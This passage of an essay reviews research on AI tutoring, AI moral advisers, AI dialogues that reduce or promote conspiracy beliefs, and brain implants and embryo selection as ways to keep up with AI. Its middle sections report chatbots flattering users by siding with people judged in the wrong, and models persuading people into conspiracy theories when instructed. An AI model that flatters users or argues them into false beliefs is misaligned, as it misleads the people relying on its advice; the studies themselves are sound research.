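Use can be even lower. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes an AI reading tutor that students were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

Asking AI for answers is much more popular. One study that Walker and colleagues review used 3.2 million records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, older students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems involving graphs, which were harder to paste. On supervised tests, their odds of solving the easily pasted problems fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the paid programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second,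 about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning.

People may also be bad at judging what helps them. In another study in the review, 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. The students still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

Any company that wants to sell learning has a problem because its customers see at once that homework takes less time and gets better marks, but may not notice that they learned less until an exam two years later. If the company's tutor refuses to give an answer, a student can get one free in another browser tab. The company also can't easily tell from its own records whether students are learning from the tutor. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data are much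 better at showing when people apply skills they already have than when they form new ones.

Teachers can fall into the same habit. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, later ran another that gave an AI assistant to some of 193 teachers. Students whose teachers had the assistant ended up less motivated than students whose teachers worked as usual. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work "with very minimal interaction".

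Some students and programmers still want to learn, however. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, but the programmers still asked the AI for explanations more often than for code, 79 times against 51. In Sierra Leone, students mainly sought direct answers in only 5 percent of their conversations. They had a teacher in the room, a partner beside them and an AI that usually replied with a question. In the 19-university trial, students who said the AI had improved their course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1, though only 41 percent of those invited answered the survey.

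Schools can make learning the easier choice by holding supervised exams, having students practice in class, and letting them move on only after they have solved a few problems alone. An adult learning on the job usually has nobody to set such rules. An employer pays for code that works today and can't be sure that a programmer who spends extra time understanding it will stay long enough for the firm to benefit.

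## AI as an adviser on reasoning and moral conduct

The difference between getting an answer and working one out also matters when people ask AI what they ought to do, as many already do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Philosophers were designing AI advisers for moral questions years before chatbots could discuss them.

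### Three designs for a moral adviser

The simplest design is an AI that people obey. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call this "exhaustive enhancement" and reject it. They propose an assistant that questions users' reasons, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to them. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a design in between, in which the user supplies the values and the AI gathers the facts and works out which option fits those values best.

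Suppose someone who earns $60,000 a year gives $600 of it to a local animal shelter. They ask an AI whether they should give more, and to whom.

An AI that acts as an authority tells someone to give $6,000 to a charity that hands out mosquito nets in countries with malaria, and they do.

Giubilini and Savulescu's AI adviser first asks a donor what they care about, and the donor answers that they want to prevent as much suffering as possible, wherever it occurs. The AI compares charities by that standard and recommends that the donor spend half their income, $30,000, on mosquito nets. Giubilini and Savulescu expect many people to find such advice excessive. The donor might decide to give a third of their income instead, or decide that they don't accept such a demanding principle. The AI would use the revised values next time.

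The Socratic assistant asks for the donor's own answer first. The donor says people should help those close to them. The AI asks what "close" means, since the donor has never met the dogs in the shelter either. It explains what the same money could do elsewhere, and asks whether the donor chose $600 for a reason or just gave the same as last year. The donor might split $3,000 between the shelter and the nets, or might keep giving $600 to the shelter but understand better why.

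One chatbot can play all three roles, depending on how people use it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that even a question can work as a command. Someone who treats the AI as an authority may hear "Are you sure you want the steak?" as an instruction to choose something else.

### Does good advice improve the person?

If all we want is good results, reliable advice is enough. Mosquito nets protect just as many children whether or not the donor understands why they paid for them.

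Landes and colleagues argue that the artificial moral adviser isn't enough to make someone a better person. They say a person's motives must improve, so that they do what is right for its own sake. They take this standard partly from work by Ingmar Persson and Savulescu, who helped design the adviser.

On this view, obeying an AI improves assisted performance but not retained ability. If the AI disappeared, the donor would probably go back to giving $600 to the shelter. Landes and colleagues compare this to driving with a navigation app, which gets people to their destination without teaching them the way. They also distinguish knowing that something is right from understanding why. A donor who knows only that they should buy mosquito nets would not know what to do after an earthquake.

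Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice makes people think. A donor who balks at advice to give away half their income has to change the principle behind it, the judgment that half is too much, or both. Philosophers call the result of this back-and-forth adjustment reflective equilibrium. Lara and Deckers answer that the user can accept or reject the advice without understanding how it follows from their values. Both sides have a point, because the adviser's value depends on the user. A donor learns very little by just paying, but may learn a lot by arguing with the advice.

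*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others instead of letting it replace their own judgment. How much weight the output deserves surely depends on the question. Few people would fault a donor for relying on experts to estimate how many deaths mosquito nets prevent. Letting an AI decide whether a foreign child matters as much as a neighbor's is much closer to what the critics object to.

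If improvement means better motives, the Socratic assistant has its own difficulty, because someone can reason very well about charity and then spend the money on a vacation. Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can't directly correct weakness of will. They reply that good arguments sometimes change what people care about, and that virtual reality could make the suffering of distant people more vivid. Both suggestions are plausible but speculative.

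### Who chooses the standard?

If people obey an AI, somebody has to decide which morality it follows. Lara and Deckers point out that neither philosophers nor the public agree on one. A survey of more than two million people about what driverless cars should do in emergencies found that moral judgments varied significantly between cultures. The AI's designers could also favor their own interests.

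An AI that everyone obeyed might also stop moral progress. If people in the early nineteenth century had built one on the opinions of their time, it might have approved of slavery. Developers could update it, but only if somebody who didn't defer to it noticed it was wrong.

Another of Lara and Deckers's arguments is less convincing today. They imagine a man who finds what look like mussels on a beach and is about to boil them when they speak to him. They argue that a computer would keep treating them as mussels because it relies on criteria that people fixed in advance. Today's language models can respond to situations that nobody planned for, and would be unlikely to ignore the fact that the mussels spoke. Lara and Deckers also believe that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity, a claim that is harder to test.

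Giubilini and Savulescu let users choose the standard, within limits set by a panel of moral experts. The panel's "moral filters" would stop the AI from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal. They answer the objection that this imposes the experts' morality by arguing that liberal societies already enforce a few basic rules, such as tolerance and respect for life, without first settling whether morality is objective. This is a good defense of a few minimal filters, but it wouldn't justify one that favored foreign charities over local ones.

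Lara and Deckers want their assistant to avoid favoring any ethical theory. That will be hard, because somebody has to decide which questions it asks. Asking what $600 could do abroad pushes the donor toward giving it there, while asking what they owe their neighbors pushes them toward giving locally. Even if the AI asks both questions, their order and wording could affect the donor's decision.

An AI meant to act on a donor's values needs the donor to supply them, but only because it is working for the donor.

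### Users with bad values

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asks what an adviser that starts from the user's principles should do if those principles are unacceptable. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that without filters, their adviser would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They hope that an adviser with filters could gradually improve people by showing them the full consequences of their principles and suggesting other values to consider.

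Landes and colleagues doubt this would happen, because the advice follows from values the user already holds, and people tend to think their values are better than other people's. The Socratic assistant questions those values, but it mostly tests whether the user's reasons are clear, consistent and factually correct. A selfish person who gives nothing, expects nothing from others and has thought it all through could pass every test.

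Questioning should work better when bad conduct rests on a factual mistake. Someone who gives nothing to overseas charities because they think aid workers steal all the money might change their mind after seeing a charity's audited accounts. The best evidence that AI can improve people's thinking concerns mistakes like this.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it.

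The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average and lowered belief in the theory by roughly 20 percent. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

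The effect also lasted. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, average belief had barely changed since the conversation. This is remarkable for such a short exchange, since people are thought to be very attached to these theories. But someone can drop one false belief without becoming better at judging the next. Belief in theories the conversation hadn't covered fell by only about 3 points.

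A more demanding test is how people judge a later event they haven't discussed with the AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two shootings, the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy. Discussing their suspicions with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with discussing something else with it, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of known facts.

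Two months after the Trump experiment, the authorities charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. Participants whom the AI had challenged about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 returning participants answered questions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. The earlier conversation had made no detectable difference to their beliefs about the shooting, but it had lowered their general belief in conspiracies by about 3 points, a result that barely reached statistical significance.

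One possible explanation is that the AI argued differently in the two experiments. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking questions. Those habits may carry over to new events better than facts do. That would support the Socratic design, but this explanation is only a guess because the follow-ups also used different events and questions.

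Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to beliefs that have long contributed to prejudice against Jews. This brings the method closer to moral improvement, though a person can stop believing such a theory and remain prejudiced.

### Advice that flatters

Researchers instructed the AI in these experiments to disagree with people, but without such instructions chatbots often agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than other people did. The 2025 version of the study, by Cheng and colleagues, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 percent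 of them that they weren't.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that was more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. Fortune (2026) reports that participants also wrote a letter to the other person, and that the flattered participants were less likely to apologize or admit fault. The flattering AI mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

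People rated the flattering AI's answers about 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. For similar reasons, students often prefer a chatbot that gives them answers. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will tend to make them more flattering. The Decoder reports that giving the AI a neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says flattery affects people even when they recognize it.

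The experiments have some weaknesses. Both groups talked to an AI, so the results don't show whether flattery is worse than no advice. The Reddit verdicts come from people who heard only one side of the story. Nobody judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, and someone who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologize. Still, an adviser that usually sides with whoever is talking to it is little help in finding out who is right.

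People may want more disagreement than this suggests. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser appealed to the person's values and recommended the decision those values seemed to favor, one recommended that decision based on other values, and one appealed to the person's values but recommended a different decision. In a dilemma about a promotion, the third might tell a devoted parent to take the job because the money would help the children. Participants chose the third adviser most often, 40 percent of the time. But these dilemmas were invented, and it is easier to enjoy being challenged when you aren't upset about a real conflict.

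Participants were also wary of handing over control. They chose none of the three advisers 38 percent of the time when the adviser would act for them, compared with 12 percent when they would only consult it.

### How the same ability can mislead

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against that theory. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

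| AI model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | –12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | –12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | –11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | –17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | –25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | –18.5 | +20.9 |

The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, but it usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This suggests that developers can build models that resist this kind of misuse, but several of the best models of early 2026 did not resist it.

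AI persuades mainly by producing a lot of relevant-sounding evidence, and few people can check it during a conversation. True and false evidence can therefore work about equally well. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments of the AI that promoted conspiracies as stronger than those of the AI that debunked them, and said it gave them more new information. The AI that promoted conspiracies also agreed with something they already half believed, so flattery may have helped.

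Telling the AI to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected how well it debunked them. But it could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. For example, a charity's chatbot could truthfully tell our donor that the charity had delivered 10,000 water filters, but leave out that most of them broke within a year.

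AI advice can still mislead people when it comes with reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice with reasons swayed people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure did, while unexplained advice had less effect. Similarly, citations made doctors more likely to accept both a language model's corrections and its mistakes.

More encouragingly, people's minds could be changed back. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. In a later experiment, one participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. The final rating was much more accurate, but swings like this suggest that some people follow whichever argument they heard last.

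A user therefore can't tell good advice from bad by how convincing, well-informed or friendly it seems. Checking an important claim against a source the AI didn't choose is more useful, as is asking another AI for the best case on the other side. A user who wants advice about a quarrel can also describe it again from the other person's point of view. If the AI now supports the other person, its first verdict was worth very little. It also helps to know who wrote the AI's instructions and what they stand to gain, though users often can't find this out.

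### Measuring moral improvement

Researchers could tell whether the Harvard students had learned physics because questions about surface tension have right answers. Changes in belief in conspiracy theories are nearly as easy to judge, since most of the theories people named are false. Moral improvement has no agreed test, and each of the obvious measures can give the wrong result.

Consistency is easy to measure, but a consistently selfish person would score well. Early opponents of slavery would have scored poorly on agreement with most people's judgments. Charitable giving is real conduct, but people may give more out of guilt or to impress someone, and people disagree about how much is enough. Landes and colleagues care most about motives, which researchers can hardly observe.

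Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a related difficulty, the bootstrapping problem. If an AI bases its advice on a person's values, and that person judges the advice by the same values, a mistake in those values may never be noticed. They admit that their adviser doesn't fully solve this, though they hope its more surprising advice would make people reconsider.

A trial could still measure several things at once. Researchers could randomly give a few thousand donors one of the three advisers or none, remove the advisers after a month and follow the donors for a year. They could record what the donors gave, how they handled an unfamiliar choice, and how well they could explain the best case for a view they rejected. People with very different values could agree that getting better at explaining a rejected view is an improvement in reasoning, but they would disagree about whether a donor who moved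 all their money from the animal shelter to mosquito nets had improved.

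## Brain implants, genetic selection and the aim of keeping up with AI

One proposal for helping people keep up with AI is to alter the brain or the genes that shape it. This is more radical than tutoring or moral advice, which can change people only through what they read, hear and practice.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer. In *The Merge*, the journalist Vance describes a hope in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will one day merge.

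Musk's case for brain implants starts from the claim that AI will keep improving until it makes unaltered people obsolete. It assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type, and that an implant could remove this bottleneck in time to matter. It also assumes that a person with a fast connection would add something the AI couldn't supply by itself, a premise that gets less attention. For example, someone who receives AlphaGo's moves through an implant is no more useful to AlphaGo than someone who receives them through an earpiece.

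### How implants read and write signals

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses, which electrodes can detect. To fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a small circle of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the person tries to move a hand, software matches the pattern of pulses to the intended movement and moves a cursor on a screen.

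Other implants decode speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is trying to make, and a language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The system can read the sentence aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice.

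AI has helped a great deal here. Card and colleagues replaced their earlier decoder with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and reached 99.2 percent accuracy on words they asked the man to repeat. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives 97.5 percent for an earlier system with an equally large vocabulary. If the tests are comparable, mistakes fell from one word in 40 to one in 125.

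An implant writes to the brain by stimulating neurons, usually with small electric currents. Deep brain stimulation does this to treat movement disorders, and sensory implants do it to produce sensations. Today's speech implants only read brain activity, and no implant can write a fact or an idea into the brain.

Neuralink's threads also displace brain tissue, which makes it harder to add many more. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an alternative in which neurons grown outside the body are placed on the brain's surface and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity and light would stimulate them, though a patent doesn't show that this works in people.

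Few people have implants so far. In November 2026 Neuralink reported more than 30 participants and received permission for a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. In September a rival, Paradromics, announced that its first participant had used its implant to speak in real time.

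### Is the connection or the brain the limit?

The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares an earlier record of 78 words a minute with typing on a smartphone and ordinary conversation. The last column below converts the speeds into bits, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English letters are so predictable from their context that each carries only about one bit.)

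| | Words per minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 5 |
| Speech implant, earlier record | 78 | 6.5 |
| A very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The system that set the record got about a quarter of the words wrong, so the record is less impressive than it looks. The man at home rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, but only 53 percent came out exactly right the first time. He could also move a cursor at 2.9 bits a second.

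Implants are also getting better at restoring speech. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a woman with ALS can produce about 80 characters a minute with more than 95 percent accuracy, or 110 with more than 90 percent. One of her two implants reads the signals behind Mandarin's tones. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A trained singer who had lost her voice used it to sing a scale.

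None of these systems is faster than an ordinary conversation, and there may be a reason to expect that they will never be much faster. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks that involve typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people perform all of them at around 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this figure counts only choices that affect the outcome of the task. For typing, that includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it.

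If people can't make such choices much faster, more electrodes will transmit each choice more accurately but won't speed up the next one. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an advanced Neuralink implant may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

The connection limits how fast someone who can't speak can communicate. The man with ALS went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to produce sound and only mouthed the words. The brain is more likely to be the limit for someone who can already talk at 13 bits a second.

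The main objection is that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. Jiang accepts that this is an open question. The count also depends on the task. Pitch adds nothing to a typed transcript, but it matters a great deal in a song. The 10 bits are therefore a measured rate for particular tasks, and the evidence doesn't establish them as a fixed limit on the mind. Still, Musk's case requires a hidden stream many times faster than speech, and nobody has found one.

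An implant could appear to beat the limit by guessing what the user wants to say. Suppose it completes a 20-word sentence from the first 5 words. The user communicates four times as fast, but the AI has written 15 of the words, and the user still has to check them. The speed comes from the person contributing less of the sentence, so this seems a poor way to stay useful. Jiang also points out that a decoder may pick up words that a person is only reading, imagining or trying not to say.

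Putting information into the brain has a similar problem. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and that the eyes work well for this. A better device would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already thinks and knows how to do. Skills would be even harder to transfer. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity would not make someone else a pianist, because the pattern would have to fit the recipient's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might speed up practice, though.

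### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection would take place before the brain develops. In in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body and can test a few cells from each embryo before implanting one. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, such as height or IQ. Parents could choose the embryo with the highest score.

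In 2014 Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their result that the best of ten embryos would on average gain 11.5 points over one chosen at random. A short formula reproduces it:

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times 15\sqrt{\frac{v}{2}}$$

Here 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and $v$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by 2 because siblings differ less than strangers, with only about half of the relevant genetic variation occurring within families. The term $e_n$ is how many standard deviations the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

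Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which corresponds to a score that predicts half the variation in IQ. The gain is then 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points. That would move an average person to about the 78th percentile.

| Share of variation predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.3 points | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
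| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

No genetic score comes close to predicting half of the variation in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a detailed cost-benefit analysis, estimates that scores of the usual kind could eventually predict at least a third, but that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would have gained only about 3 IQ points. Scores have improved since then, and in 2022 Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build one that predicts 12 to 16 percent of the variation in years of schooling. But schooling isn't the same as IQ, and such scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they also reflect the homes that parents with certain genes provide, which siblings share. If a score effectively captures a tenth of the variation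 in IQ, parents choosing among five embryos can expect to gain about 4 points.

Even that assumes the best embryo survives. Couples typically have about five embryos, and some are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. When the same analysis modeled these losses for two groups of real patients, using 2016 scores, the expected gain fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

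A larger gain would require far more embryos or several rounds of selection. Shulman first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Each round might take six months or less instead of a human generation, and IQ could in theory rise by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. The children would be less closely related to the people raising them, and nobody knows what side effects such extreme selection would have.

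AI has probably mattered less for genetic scores than for implants, because the scores come mostly from ordinary statistics applied to more and more people. It could matter more for gene editing, which requires knowing which variants cause a difference. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts how changing a single letter of DNA affects gene activity. Editing for intelligence would still be hard, since each variant has a tiny effect and every edit risks damaging the cell.

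All these methods also share a delay that better biology can't remove. A child conceived in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2055. By comparison, the best AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

### Running a brain on a computer

Brain emulation would avoid the delay by scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. The emulation could then be copied or run faster than the original. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. AI traced most of the wiring in microscope images, and people spent years correcting its mistakes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning.

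Emulations might not stay useful either. If an AI could do an emulation's job with a hundredth of the computing power, an employer could run a hundred AIs for the same price. People also disagree about whether an emulation would be the person who was scanned or only a copy.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T went on sale. A cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racecar, but engineers would build the racecar first, even if work on the horse began up to 20 years earlier, because they wouldn't have to make the racecar's parts work inside a horse. Research on implants could even widen the gap between people and AI, since a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge might help AI developers before it helped surgeons.

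Musk could reply that a merged person wouldn't be competing with AI, because each improvement in the AI would improve the combined person too. The pair would perform better, but the human might contribute nothing to that performance.

The comparison is most convincing if AI development continues at full speed. If governments slowed or stopped it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, people would have much more time to improve themselves. The two support enhancing human intelligence because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, even though they could never compete with a superintelligence.

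### Three aims of enhancement

Matching AI is the aim with the least evidence behind it. The best implants are still slower than speech, and embryo selection would add a few IQ points decades later. AI has already proved theorems that the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove. Those mathematicians' advantage over the average person is much larger than any gain in the table above.

Understanding and guiding AI is more realistic, since people can supervise work they couldn't have done themselves if they have good ways to check it. A small rise in average IQ could also produce many more exceptional people. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, about 1 in 260 would, nearly three times as many. But according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF to raise their children's IQ. If a tenth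 of the population gained 5 points and the rest gained nothing, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 18 percent.

Nobody has tested whether people enhanced in this way would be better at making AI safe. Some of them might work on making AI more powerful instead. High intelligence also doesn't guarantee good judgment, and many of the people now racing to build advanced AI are extremely intelligent. For the next few years, training more people to study AI safety looks far quicker than producing smarter ones. If a long pause in AI development were likely, the case for enhancement would be much stronger.

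The third aim is to help people live better, and there is already good evidence that implants do this for people with severe paralysis. The man with ALS talks with his family and friends through his implant and has kept a full-time job. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralyzed for eight years and tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. He told Vance, "I just draw in resources," and said he gave nothing back. The implant gave him a new way to play games and use a computer, and the hope of helping others by taking part in research.

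Erler and Müller call some of these devices "therapeutic enhancements" because they restore an ordinary ability by giving someone an unusual one, controlling a machine by thought. The person's abilities still depend on the device, so the man loses his new way of communicating when his carers disconnect it. There is no comparable evidence that an implant would be worth brain surgery for a healthy person who can already type and speak.

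### Safety, coercion, privacy and fairness

Implant surgery can cause bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept these risks, but they are much harder to justify for someone who only wants to send emails slightly faster. Erler and Müller would apply the safety standards for medical implants to enhancement implants, including licensed surgeons and certified devices. They would also hold manufacturers liable when a malfunction harms someone and the user isn't to blame. Responsibility is less clear if an implant acts on a passing thought that the user didn't intend to act on.

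Coercion worries them most in the military, where soldiers have to obey orders. They think pressure on civilians to have surgery is less relevant for now, and they defend some pressure to use non-surgical devices. Requiring staff to wear a headset that monitors attention may be no worse than requiring them to do training. But some researchers doubt that these headsets measure attention reliably, and an employer could punish staff for a false reading.

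Erler and Müller are right about the present, but coercion would become a much bigger problem if Musk's argument succeeded. If people needed an implant to stay employable, refusing one would mean giving up their income. And if everyone got one, all of them would have taken the risk without gaining an advantage over other workers.

A brain implant could also reveal to a company or a hacker things its user never chose to say. If the implant can send signals to the brain as well as read them, a hacker who took control of it might interfere with the user's brain. Erler and Müller call for strong security rules and meaningful consent, but admit that more than 90 percent of internet users accept terms they haven't read. They don't think monitoring attention necessarily violates mental privacy, since teachers already notice which students are distracted. They take more seriously the objections that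 monitoring would make people feel watched all day and that people may have a right to let their minds wander. Card and colleagues gave their participant a privacy mode that stops the system from recording his data, which an employer or army might not offer.

Erler and Müller worry that people who can't afford enhancement will fall further behind at school and at work. They see no simple solution, but say training could help people who have the devices and struggle to use them. They also suggest judging workers by what they achieve rather than by how attentive their brains appear. Embryo selection could pass an advantage on to the next generation, and the child, unlike an adult choosing an implant, has no say. The unfairness would be greatest if enhancement worked well enough to determine who still had a job. If it adds only a few IQ points while AI overtakes everyone, enhanced and unenhanced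 people will both need another way to make a living.
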